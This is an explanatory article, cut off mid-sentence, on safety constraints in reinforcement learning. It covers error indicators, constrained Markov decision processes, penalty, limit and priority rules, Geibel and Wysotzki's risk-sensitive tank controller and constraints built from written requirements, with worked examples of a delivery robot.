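# Safety constraints as reward vectors in reinforcement learning: error indicators, constrained decision processes and priority ordering

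## From a single reward to a vector of task reward and error indicators

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, called the reward, that rates the step. Over many trials, it adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists uses including games, robotics, data-centre cooling, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models.

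In the standard design, a reinforcement learning agent receives a single number as its reward at each step. This design rests on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that anything people might mean by a goal comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to find the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true.

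Safety requirements are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. A delivery robot should deliver parcels quickly without running into people, but nobody has a good answer to how many parcels one collision is worth. Much of the work in safe reinforcement learning therefore uses one signal for the task and a separate signal for each safety requirement, which together form a vector at each step. This only postpones the question, because the designer still needs a rule for choosing behaviour based on a vector of results.

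### A delivery robot as a decision process

The usual mathematical model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward for each step. For a small robot that delivers parcels along a town's pavements, the state might consist of its position, its battery charge and the colour of the next traffic light. Its actions are to drive on, turn, wait or return to the charger. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. For example, driving on at a wet kerb might move the robot forward nine times in ten and leave it stuck otherwise. The reward could be 10 for a delivered parcel and 0 for every other step.

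The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*). If the past does matter, for example because the motor overheats after a long climb, the designer has to include the motor's temperature in the state.

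Each action gives the robot an immediate reward and also changes the rewards it can get later. The *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* describes MDPs as models of this situation, in which the action with the largest immediate reward can be a bad choice because of what happens afterward. For example, a robot that skips the charger makes one more delivery but then runs out of power at the roadside.

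A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, or a probability for each action. It is deterministic if it always gives one definite action. To score a policy, add up the rewards of a run, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones, and average over everything that chance can do:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

This average is the value of the policy. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the robot can reach a customer in two ways. If it crosses a busy street, it makes the delivery in the third step, which is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. If it takes the footbridge, it makes the delivery in the sixth step, which is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. If one street crossing in ten ends in a collision that stops the robot for good, the value of the street route falls to 0.9 × 8.1, or about 7.3. This is still higher than the value of the footbridge route,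 so a robot that maximises value will cross the street. A collision lowers the value only because the delivery is missed, since the reward doesn't account for the person the robot hit.

### Safety properties and error indicators

A safety property is a statement about the agent's behaviour that should hold, such as "the robot never touches a pedestrian". An error state is a state that violates the property. The matching error indicator is a signal that equals 1 when the agent violates the property and 0 otherwise. With k safety properties, each step yields the reward vector

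(r, e₁, …, eₖ)

where r is the task reward and e₁ to eₖ are the indicators. If e₁ watches for contact with pedestrians and e₂ for driving in the cycle lane, a robot that delivers a parcel from the cycle lane produces (10, 0, 1).

Each component has its own expected sum over a run, so a policy has a vector of values instead of a single value. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of agents with several goals, starts from the same construction, which *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) defines for any number of rewards. The only adjustment here is to the sign of the safety components, because the agent should keep them low.

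Vectors have no natural ranking, but one policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every component and better on at least one. A designer can discard dominated policies, but this usually leaves many candidates, including fast, risky policies and slow, careful ones.

Some researchers doubt that the extra signals are worth adding. *ROSARL* (2023), which proposes a way to learn safe behaviour from rewards alone, argues that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward, and that the effort would be better spent on one good reward function. This objection is stronger where violations are hard to recognise, as with a harmful sentence in a chatbot's answer, than where a sensor can detect them. For example, a contact switch on the bumper can report a collision without anyone deciding how bad collisions are.

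### The constrained Markov decision process

The most common formal home for such signals is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary MDP is a list (S, A, P, r, γ, μ): the states S, the actions A, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the task reward r(s, a), the discount factor γ and the distribution μ of starting states. A CMDP adds cost functions c₁, …, cₖ and budgets d₁, …, dₖ. A cost is any safety signal that adds up over time and that the agent should keep low; an error indicator is the case in which the cost can only be 0 or 1. Each policy has an expected total cost for each signal,

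Cᵢ(π) = E[ cᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γcᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²cᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

and the problem is to

maximise V(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, k.

A policy that respects every limit is feasible. With no cost functions at all, the problem is an ordinary MDP again.

With γ = 0.9, a collision in the twenty-first step counts as only 0.12 of a collision. Such discounting makes sense for money but very little sense for injuries, so Wachi and colleagues give costs their own discount factor, and Geibel and Wysotzki set it to 1 so that a late error counts in full.

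A budget on an expected cost also limits only the average. If half of all runs contain no errors and half contain two, the policy meets a budget of one error per run. Wachi and colleagues contrast this with formulations that require every run to stay within its budget with probability 1. These stricter formulations usually give more safety and less reward.

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows with a two-state example that in a CMDP the best policy may have to be random and may depend on where the process starts. In the example, only the next step counts. Moving from the left state to the right earns 1 on the task and −1 on a second score, which must average at least 0. Staying on the left earns 0 on both, and staying on the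 right earns 1 on both. If the process starts on the left with probability 0.75, always moving right from there gives an average second score of −0.5, which breaks the limit. Never moving respects the limit and earns an average of 0.25 on the task. Moving with probability 1/3 brings the average second score to exactly 0 and earns 0.5 on the task. If the process instead starts on the left with probability 0.6, the best policy moves with probability 2/3.

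Little randomness is needed. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that if a problem with k limits has a feasible policy, some optimal policy uses at most k more actions than a deterministic one. With a single limit and finitely many states, the robot would need to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state.

Engineers may still reject randomised policies. Szepesvári mentions accountability and explainability as reasons, with autonomous driving as an example, and Geibel and Wysotzki restrict themselves to deterministic policies partly to keep the agent predictable. But Szepesvári also shows that checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, whereas the same check for randomised policies only requires solving a set of linear inequalities.

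### Three ways to choose a policy

The rest of the comparison needs only one safety property. Let ρ(π) be the risk of a policy π, the probability that it ever enters an error state. Risk can also be written as an expected sum of costs, so it fits into a CMDP. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) sets out the available rules, which are given below in terms of value and risk.

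- Penalty: maximise V(π) − M·ρ(π), where M is a fixed amount.
- Limit: maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π) ≤ ω, where ω is the largest permitted risk.
- Priority: minimise ρ(π), and use V(π) only to choose among policies with the same lowest risk.

During training, the penalty rule subtracts M from the task reward whenever an error occurs. This turns the vector back into a single number that any standard algorithm can maximize, which is much of the reason the rule is popular. Algorithms for the limit rule often use a penalty too, but they adjust its weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, during training.

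The priority rule is a lexicographic order, which ranks a vector u above a vector v if u is larger in the first component where they differ. Here the vector is (−ρ, V), so a higher first component means less risk. A softer version keeps every policy whose risk is within a slack τ of the lowest attainable, then picks the one with the highest value.

### Four policies under each rule

Suppose the robot's designer can choose among four deterministic policies. A crosses streets wherever that saves time, B crosses only at lights, C takes the footbridge whenever there is one, and D crosses anywhere, but only on quiet streets. The table gives each policy's value V, its risk ρ, and its penalised score V − Mρ for several values of M. The values and risks are chosen for easy arithmetic rather than realism.

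| Policy | Value | Risk | Score, M = 10 | Score, M = 20 | Score, M = 50 | Score, M = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | −30.0 |
| B | 7 | 0.05 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 | −3.0 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| D | 8 | 0.12 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 2.0 | −16.0 |

Policy A has 3 more value than B and 0.15 more risk, so the two tie at a penalty of M = 3 / 0.15 = 20. B has 5 more value than C and 0.04 more risk, so they tie at M = 125. A therefore scores highest when M is below 20, B when M is between 20 and 125, and C when M is above 125.

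No penalty M makes D the best policy, because D beats A only when M exceeds 25 and beats B only when M is below about 14.3. Yet no other policy in the table dominates D. A weighted sum misses D because D lies below the straight line from A to B in a plot of value against risk, and weighted sums can only pick out points on the upper edge of the plot. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between all undominated policies and those on the convex hull, the outer edge that weighted sums can reach.

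A risk limit of 0.10 rules out A and D, which leaves B as the best deterministic choice, with value 7. The robot can do better by choosing at random. If it follows A with probability 1/3 and B otherwise, its risk is 0.20/3 + 2 × 0.05/3 = 0.10 and its value is 10/3 + 14/3 = 8. This meets the limit only on average, because pedestrians still face a risk of 0.20 on the days when the robot follows A.

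Strict priority for safety selects C, which has the lowest risk. With a slack of 0.05, every policy with a risk of up to 0.06 is eligible, and B is chosen because it has the highest value among them.

A designer who sets a penalty does not know what risk will result. Raising M from 19 to 21, for example, lowers the robot's risk from 0.20 to 0.05. The penalty needed also depends on local conditions. If any collision happens in the second step, a penalty above roughly 15 is enough to send the robot over the bridge instead of across the busy street. In a calmer town, where only one crossing in fifty ends in a collision, it takes about 113. With a penalty of 20, the robot would therefore take the bridge in the busy town and cross the street in the calmer one. The designer may want this trade-off, but it does not set a level of safety. Geibel and Wysotzki raise the same complaint about large negative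 rewards for error states, and add a moral objection. For a chemical plant the return corresponds to the yield, and it seems wrong to them to include an explosion that may kill people in the same measure.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) warns that too large a penalty can keep an agent from exploring enough, while too small a penalty leads to hazardous behaviour. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example from deep learning more generally, in which at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a penalty coefficient that met this one requirement took seven full training runs, two to bracket the target and five to narrow the search. They also see a problem of accountability, because anyone can relax a requirement by lowering a coefficient and the change looks like routine tuning. They direct their criticism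 at non-negotiable requirements and accept that a penalty may be the better tool for preferences.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty can miss the constrained solution, as it misses D. In reinforcement learning, however, policies that randomise can fill in the gaps between the combinations of value and risk that deterministic policies attain. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) concludes that weighted sums then reach every Pareto-optimal policy, meaning every policy that no other dominates. A mixture of A and B with D's risk of 0.12 has a value of 8.4, which makes it a better choice than D unless the designer requires a deterministic policy.

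However, a policy can maximise the penalised reward without being the only one that does. At M = 20, policies A and B and all their mixtures have the same score of 6, including the mixture that exactly meets the limit of 0.10. An algorithm that maximises the penalised reward may well return A instead of that mixture. Szepesvári identifies this as the flaw in the idea that the right conversion factor turns a CMDP into an ordinary MDP. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) similarly shows that no fixed reward on states and actions can, in general, express a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs.

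A designer can also penalize only the risk above the limit, which requires an estimate of the policy's overall risk. Between A and B, each additional unit of risk adds 20 units of value, so a penalty of more than 20 per unit of excess makes the mixture at 0.10 the unique optimum. If the penalty is instead W times the square of the excess, the best mixture exceeds the limit by 10/W, which shrinks as W grows but never reaches zero. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm for safe reinforcement learning, states that smooth penalties typically become exact only as their weight goes to infinity, and that large weights make training noisier and the agent overcautious.

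A limit states the requirement explicitly, in units that an outsider can check, but the designer must know what is attainable. With ω = 0.005, none of the four policies is feasible, so the problem has no solution. With ω = 0.25, the limit has no effect, and A wins just as it would without one. The rule also doesn't reward safety beyond the limit. A fifth policy with value 7.01 and risk 0.10 would displace B, despite having twice the risk.

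The priority order always selects a policy, but it can give up a lot of value for a small reduction in risk. Choosing C over B gives up 5 of B's 7 units of value to lower the risk by 0.04, and the order would still choose C if B were worth 7,000. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that such an order suits only objectives that must not be traded against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice. Estimation error is also a problem. With 1,000 simulated runs, an estimate of a risk near 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.003, so a strict order between policies with risks of 0.010 and 0.011 would mostly reflect noise. Slack helps with both problems, but it is relative to the lowest attainable risk. Where that is 0.30, a slack of 0.05 allows a policy with a risk of 0.35.

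### Whether, how often and how badly

So far the safety signal has answered one question, whether an error ever happens. A signal can also measure how often errors happen or how bad they are, and the three measures can rank the same policies differently. For a single safety property with indicator eₜ at step t, and a graded cost cₜ that rises with the harm done, they are:

- Occurrence: the probability that eₜ = 1 at some step of the run.
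- Frequency: the expected number of steps with eₜ = 1.
- Severity: the expected sum of the costs cₜ.

A hypothetical robot gets stuck against a hedge in one run out of a hundred and brushes it for 50 steps. Another robot bumps into one pedestrian, once, in twenty runs out of a hundred. The hedge robot is far safer by occurrence, at 0.01 against 0.20, but worse by frequency, with 0.5 errors per run against 0.2. If each step of brushing a hedge has a weight of 0.01 and each bump into a pedestrian 0.8, the hedge robot is safer again, at 0.005 against 0.16.

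When neither is discounted, the probability of at least one error (occurrence) never exceeds the expected number of errors (frequency). Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a limit on occurrence, which is hard to handle directly, with a limit on frequency. The replacement is conservative and can be much stricter than the original limit. For example, a limit of 0.1 errors per run rules out the hedge robot, although 99 of its 100 runs have no errors.

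Scoring harms by severity brings back the exchange rate that separate signals seemed to avoid, this time between one harm and another. Someone has to decide that a bump is 80 times as bad as a brush. Two indicators, one for light contact and one for hard contact, each with its own limit, would remove the need for the figure of 80 but add another limit to set. An average also treats a cost of 1 in one run out of a thousand exactly like a cost of 0.001 in every run, which few people would accept if the cost of 1 stands for a death.

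If a run ends at the first error, the count can only be 0 or 1, so counting errors is the same as recording whether one occurred. Geibel and Wysotzki make error states terminal partly for this reason. They also argue that in their control problem, later violations "do not make things worse" with respect to the constraint, because the first one has already broken it. For a robot that keeps driving after hitting someone, the same convention would omit every further collision from the count.

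## Risk as the probability of an error state: the tank controller of Geibel and Wysotzki

When a run ends at its first error, a learning algorithm can estimate the probability of that error the same way it estimates future reward. Geibel and Wysotzki used this in their 2005 method, which they applied to a tank in a chemical plant. The tank collects liquid from two random inflows and feeds a distillation column, which separates the liquid into two substances. The column works best when the tank's outflow stays at a specified rate, but a controller that never changes the outflow will sometimes let the tank get too full or too empty. The task reward measures how close the outflow stays to the specified rate, and the risk is the probability that the tank breaks one of its limits during the run.

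### Risk as a second value function

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms estimate sums of per-step signals, whereas risk is the probability that a run reaches an error state at any point. To express this probability as a sum, Geibel and Wysotzki add an artificial state η to the MDP. A run that reaches an error state or ends harmlessly, for example at a goal, moves to η in the next step and stays there. The risk signal r̄ is 1 on the move from an error state to η and 0 on every other move.

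A run with an error might then produce the signals 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … while a harmless run produces only zeros. The sum is 1 if the run contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. If an error happens with probability ρ, the average sum is 1 × ρ + 0 × (1 − ρ), so

ρ(π) = E[ r̄₀ + r̄₁ + r̄₂ + … ]

with no discount factor. The signal comes on leaving the error state because a run may also start in one. Such a run never enters an error state, but its risk should be 1.

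The same identity holds if the process continues after an error. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) adds a flag to the state that is 1 until a limit is first violated and 0 from then on. The drop from 1 to 0 serves as the signal. A run can have only one first violation, so the probabilities of a first violation at each step add up to the probability of any violation, even if the run never ends.

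With risk in this form, the agent can keep two estimates for each state x and action u. Q(x, u) is the expected total reward after taking u in x and then following the policy, and Q̄(x, u) is the probability of an error under the same conditions. Researchers now call a learned function like Q̄ a risk critic.

### Why variance misses an overflowing tank

Most earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning dealt with the variance of the total reward or with its worst outcomes. The tank example shows that these measures can differ greatly from the probability of an error. The reward at each step is −(F − 0.8)², where F is the outflow and 0.8 is the specified rate. A controller that always chooses 0.8 earns a total of 0 in every run, so the variance is zero and the worst outcome is also the best possible.

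The tank level starts at 0.4 and has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. With the average inflows in the experiment, a constant outflow of 0.8 brings the level to 0.74 after four steps. The inflows have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring steps, so the level after four steps has a standard deviation of about 0.02. At this step alone, the level is above the upper limit in roughly three runs out of ten.

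Geibel and Wysotzki also tried an algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch, which has a parameter for moving between risk-seeking and risk-averse behaviour. The algorithm learned the constant outflow of 0.8, and changing the parameter made no real difference. A variance measure would reflect the overflows if the designer subtracted a penalty for them from the reward, but the designer would then have to choose the penalty.

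### The weight ξ and the search for a feasible policy

To find a good policy within the risk limit ω, Geibel and Wysotzki score each action by ξQ − Q̄, where the weight ξ sets how much value counts against risk. After a move from x to x′ with action u, reward r and risk signal r̄, the agent updates both estimates:

Q(x, u) ← (1 − α)·Q(x, u) + α·( r + γQ(x′, u\*) )

Q̄(x, u) ← (1 − α)·Q̄(x, u) + α·( r̄ + Q̄(x′, u\*) )

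The learning rate α determines how much one new observation changes the estimate. The action u\* has the highest score in x′, and if two actions tie, the agent takes the one with the higher Q. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári had worked with such orderings in 1998. Both updates use the same u\*, so both estimates describe the same policy. If each used its own best action, Q̄ would give the risk of a careful policy that the agent isn't following.

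The search for the weight ξ starts at ξ = 0, where only risk counts. The agent learns an approximate minimum-risk policy, which also shows whether the risk limit ω is attainable. It then raises ξ by a small step, resets the learning rate to 1 and learns again from the old estimates until the policy settles. It repeats this until the risk exceeds ω, then returns the last policy that met the limit. The user only has to set ω.

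The delivery robot's four policies from the previous section show what this search can miss. Suppose the risk limit is 0.12. At ξ = 0, policy C scores best, with value 2 and risk 0.01. Policy B, with value 7 and risk 0.05, overtakes C at ξ = 0.04/5 = 0.008. Policy A, with value 10 and risk 0.20, overtakes B at ξ = 0.15/3 = 0.05. Since A breaks the limit, the search stops and returns B.

Policy D, with a value of 8 and a risk of exactly 0.12, would have been better, but no weighted sum selects it. The mixture of A and B with the same risk would be better still, with a value of 8.4.

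Geibel and Wysotzki call their algorithm a heuristic and accept that its results are generally suboptimal. A designer who allows randomisation can close the gap to the optimum. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) bracket the right weight between two values, repeatedly halve the interval and mix the policies from its two ends. For the robot, this would give the mixture of A and B.

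The weight ξ multiplies the value, so a large ξ puts value first and uses risk only to break ties. Geibel and Wysotzki remark that the best policy becomes lexicographically optimal as ξ goes to infinity, which in the context of safety can be misread as giving priority to avoiding errors. Every ξ above 0.05 selects A, the most dangerous of the four policies. A small positive ξ puts safety first, and any ξ between 0 and 0.008 selects C.

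### Discounted risk and its link to penalties

Dividing the score ξV − ρ by ξ gives V − ρ/ξ, which is the penalty rule with M = 1/ξ. The search therefore starts with an infinite penalty and gradually lowers it. For the robot, the switches at ξ = 0.008 and ξ = 0.05 correspond to the penalties of 125 and 20 at which the best policy changed in the previous section.

In training, however, subtracting 1/ξ from the reward at each error has exactly this effect only if reward and risk share a discount factor, because the algorithm discounts the penalty along with the reward. If the shared factor γ is below 1, the agent is really limiting a discounted risk:

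ρ_γ(π) = E[ r̄₀ + γr̄₁ + γ²r̄₂ + … ]

There is a good technical reason to accept this. When the value is discounted and the risk is not, their relative weight changes during the run. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for 0.35 of its size, while an error ten steps ahead counts in full. Ten steps later, the reward also counts in full, and the agent may accept a danger it originally ruled out. There may then be no fixed deterministic policy that is optimal for the weighted score, and learning can alternate between policies. With a shared discount factor below 1, finitely many states and a fixed ξ, Geibel and Wysotzki can guarantee that learning converges to an optimal policy.

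The drawback is that discounting understates late errors, as noted in the previous section. With γ = 0.9, an error at step 50 counts as only about 0.005. A robot with a 1 per cent chance of a collision at every step is certain to collide eventually if it keeps driving, so its risk is 1. Its discounted risk is only about 0.08, which would satisfy a limit of 0.1.

Geibel and Wysotzki suggest keeping both estimates. The agent learns with the discounted risk, and the search uses the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop raising ξ. They also mention that discounting can be interpreted as a 1 − γ chance of the process ending at each step, and they think the extra weight it puts on near errors may suit tasks with very long runs. Discounting makes less sense for a plant that will certainly still be operating at step 50.

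Cordiano and colleagues avoid the trade-off by including the current discount, γᵗ, in the state. The policy can then depend on how much time has passed, and the risk needs no discount, but the agent must learn over a larger state space.

### The grid world

Geibel and Wysotzki first tested the algorithm on a grid of 6 by 6 squares. Eleven error states fill two adjoining edges. One goal is at (2, 2), next to the error states, and the other is at (6, 6), in the opposite corner. The agent can move in four directions, but with probability 0.21 it slips and moves in one of the other three. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9. Entering an error state carries no direct penalty but ends the run, so the agent loses the chance of a reward.

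The risk limit of 0.13 applied separately to every state outside the error edges. The minimum-risk policy met the limit everywhere and had an average value of 0.442 over the starting states. It lost some value by heading for the distant goal from squares such as (3, 3). The maximum-value policy averaged 0.46 but broke the limit at (5, 2) and (2, 5). From either square, the near goal is three steps away along the row or column beside the error states. If slips are equally likely in each of the three wrong directions, each step has a 0.07 chance of ending in an error, which adds up to a risk of about 0.2.

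The search stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy that met the limit in every non-error state. Geibel and Wysotzki describe this policy as lying between the other two but don't report its value. It could have gained at most 0.018, or about 4 per cent, over the minimum-risk policy, so the experiment mainly shows that the search works as intended. In theory the policy could have oscillated, because the value was discounted and the risk was not, but it settled as the learning rate fell. Learning with the discounted risk led to the same policy.

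### Controlling the tank

The tank problem comes from Li, Wendt, Arellano-Garcia and Wozny (2002). A run has 16 steps, and at each step the controller chooses one of 21 outflow rates between 0.55 and 1.05. The level then changes by 0.1 times the difference between inflow and outflow. The average inflow starts at 1.8, falls to 0.2 for five steps and recovers to 1.2, so a good controller has to make room early and save liquid for later.

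The safety requirement is a joint chance constraint, which means that all limits must hold at every step of a run with probability at least p:

P( 0.25 ≤ y(t) ≤ 0.75 for t = 1, …, 16 ) ≥ p

where y(t) is the tank level. This is the same as a risk limit of ω = 1 − p. Engineers often replace such a constraint with a separate one for each step, so that a total risk of 0.1 becomes 0.1/16, or about 0.006, per step. Cordiano and colleagues note that this can be overcautious, like the limit on the frequency of errors in the previous section. Geibel and Wysotzki's signal counts each failed run only once.

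Li and colleagues solved the problem by mathematical optimisation, which relied on the tank level obeying a linear equation and the inflows having a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Their solution is an open-loop controller, a list of 16 outflow rates fixed in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki instead trained two controllers on simulated runs, which requires neither property. One was open-loop, and the other was closed-loop, meaning that it read the tank level before each decision.

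The open-loop controller's state had to include all past actions, up to 15 of them, because the risk depends on both the time step and how much liquid the controller has already let out. The closed-loop controller's state needed only the time and the current level.

The table gives the total squared deviation from the specified outflow, so lower is better. The figures for the learned controllers are averages over ten training runs, with each resulting policy tested in 1,000 runs. Their standard deviations are in brackets.

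| Controller | Reads the tank level | Risk limit 0.2 | Risk limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, open loop | No | 0.0104 (0.0003) | 0.0622 (0.0047) |
| Learned, closed loop | Yes | 0.0076 (0.0019) | 0.0200 (0.0048) |

The closed-loop controller has the lowest deviation in both columns, and at a risk limit of 0.1 its deviation is less than half that of Li and colleagues' controller. But it observes the tank level, which their controller does not, so it can let out more when the tank fills faster than expected. A fixed list of rates has to be cautious enough for all likely inflows. Comparing the two open-loop controllers is fairer. The learned one is about 15 per cent better at the looser limit and 28 per cent worse at the stricter one, so most of the closed-loop controller's advantage seems to come from observing the level. Geibel and Wysotzki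 mention that one could also close the loop around a planned list by replanning at each step, but they did not test this.

Adding more information to the state, namely the two previous levels, also improved the closed-loop controller's weighted score for many values of ξ. Neighbouring inflows are strongly correlated, so a rapid rise in the level suggests that more liquid is coming.

In the full problem, the concentrations of the two substances also had to stay within limits, and the inflow concentrations had a distribution with two peaks. The equations are no longer linear, which is the kind of case Geibel and Wysotzki designed their method for. The lowest risk the algorithm reached was 0.062, so it could not have met a limit of 0.05. Geibel and Wysotzki assume that a controller with more measurements could reach a lower risk, so 0.062 describes this learner and its inputs rather than the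 plant. They do not compare their method with another one on this problem. They also used a single risk signal for all the limits, so the result does not show whether the level or the concentrations caused the errors. Later methods give each requirement its own indicator.

### Errors in learning and in use

A limit of ω = 0.1 still allows one run in ten to fail. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) therefore calls the guarantee of a constrained MDP in process control purely statistical.

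For the tank, compliance with the risk limit is also judged from an estimate. Geibel and Wysotzki used neural networks to generalise between tank levels, and they acknowledge that learning may then diverge or settle on a poor policy. They therefore cannot guarantee the controller's risk in advance and can only measure it after training. With 1,000 test runs, an estimated risk of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.01. The estimates were noisy enough that taking the largest ξ worked less well than comparing the policies for every ξ tried and choosing the one with the highest value among those that met the limit. This method tends to favour policies whose risk happens to be underestimated.

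Avoiding errors during training is a separate problem. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, adopt the distinction between error states and other states, and point out that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it as undesirable. This is harmless in a simulated tank but could be disastrous in a real one. Their own algorithm starts from a safe but mediocre controller and adds small random changes to its actions. It defines risk differently: a state is risky if it is unlike any in the agent's memory, and in such a state the agent hands control back to the original controller.

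Ending the run at the first error can also improve the controller's return. Geibel and Wysotzki set the value of an error state to zero, on the grounds that the controller could go back to the specified outflow once the constraint has failed. All other rewards in the tank problem are zero or negative, so an early error avoids the penalties for any later deviations. The controller therefore has a small incentive to fail in runs that would otherwise incur large penalties, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. Ending runs early may also make the closed-loop figures in the table slightly too favourable.

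Geibel and Wysotzki do not report that their controller exploited this incentive, but Schmid and colleagues show that it can matter. In their simulations, a robot had to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.6 while driving as little as possible. Where a narrow gap offered a risky short cut, the standard controller often stayed near the start instead of heading for the target, at an average cost of 0.68, and took a long, safe route in the other runs, at a cost of 16.23. When Schmid and colleagues stopped counting the cost of failed runs, the robot used the gap. The cost of successful runs fell to 14.31, although the average over all runs rose from 9.46 to 11.39. A tank with a risk limit of 0.1 leaves much less room for this behaviour. Still, where failure means a crash, it makes little sense to count the fuel saved by crashing as a benefit.

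### Low risk from every state

In the tank problem, the risk limit applied only to the starting state, whereas in the grid world it applied to every state. A limit on the starting state alone can permit dangerous behavior in states that are rarely reached. Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot and rarely ends up in the middle of a road, but drives recklessly whenever it does. Its risk from the depot may be low even though its risk from the road is very high. A limit on every state would rule out this behavior if there were a safer way off the road.

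If the policy must also be deterministic, this stricter requirement can prevent learning from converging. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2022) shows this with an agent that has only one decision to make. In the first state it can go left, towards a failure, or right, towards a second state. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. From the second state, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and returns to the first state with probability 0.7. Each step gives a reward of −1, so going left increases the expected total reward by ending the run sooner. The risk limit is 0.85.

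An agent that always goes right fails with probability 0.59. If it went left once and then right whenever it came back, it would fail with probability 0.82. This is within the limit, so the agent switches to going left. But now it goes left every time and fails with probability 0.89, which exceeds the limit, so it returns to going right. Going left once then looks acceptable again, and the cycle never ends. The estimate of 0.82 is correct for a single departure from the safe policy, but the agent uses it to justify a permanent change.

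This problem arises when an algorithm checks each action against the limit using the risk estimates of its current policy. Lee and colleagues found the same behaviour in a larger grid with a cliff. Over a wide range of limits around 0.8, the algorithm's estimates indicated that the policy was safe when its true risk was above the limit. The oscillation that Geibel and Wysotzki describe is a different problem, caused by unequal discount factors.

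Lee and colleagues' remedy is to make the constraints recursive, so that an action stays forbidden once it has failed a check. In the two-state example, the agent tries going left, finds a risk of 0.89 and from then on always goes right. But early in learning the estimates are little better than random, and a permanent ban based on one of them could exclude a good action. Lee and colleagues therefore apply the checks over increasing time horizons. They first exclude actions whose risk of failure in the next step is too high, since this risk doesn't depend on later behaviour. Then they check the risk within two steps, assuming that the agent follows the policy from the first check, and so on up to a horizon of N steps. The set of permitted actions can only shrink, so with finitely many actions it eventually stops changing. If no permitted action remains in some state, the agent takes the least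 dangerous one.

In the cliff grid, with a horizon of 15 steps, this removed both the oscillation and the violations. However, the algorithm needs a model of the transition probabilities, and its risk estimates tend to be too high, so it can forbid actions that are safe enough. In a later paper, *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023), Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki derive an update rule they prove stable, but it produces even more cautious policies. They then relax it with adaptive hysteresis, which makes the algorithm slower to switch back and forth. The relaxed version gives less cautious policies than either of the other two and is stable on the two-state example, but it is a heuristic.

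## One indicator for each written requirement: synthesis from task specifications

Geibel and Wysotzki used a single risk signal for all of the tank's limits, but a designer with a written list of requirements can give each safety requirement its own indicator. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) turn such a list into a constrained MDP and then train a policy in small steps, with a statistical test before each one. Berducci and Grosu mention more than 200 requirements for autonomous driving, from traffic rules to comfort.

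### Turning requirements into signals

The running example is a cart that balances a hinged pole while moving along a track. An obstacle hangs above the track, and an upright pole would hit it. To reach its target, the cart has to let the pole tip, pass under the obstacle and catch the pole again.

| Class | Requirement | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The pole never falls | First cost |
| Safety | The pole never touches the obstacle | Second cost |
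| Safety | The cart never leaves the track's limits | Third cost |
| Target | The cart reaches the target in bounded time | Task reward |
| Comfort | The pole stays nearly upright as often as possible | Shaping term |

Each cost is an error indicator with its own budget, so the designer only has to detect violations, not rate their severity. The task reward is 1 for every safe step into a state where the target requirement holds, and 0 for all other steps. An episode ends at the first safety violation, at the time limit or when the agent achieves its goal.

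With so sparse a reward, an untrained agent may go a long time without receiving any. Berducci and Grosu therefore add a shaping term, a small extra reward for progress. They score how nearly the target and comfort requirements hold in a state s, from 0 to 1, and combine the scores into a potential:

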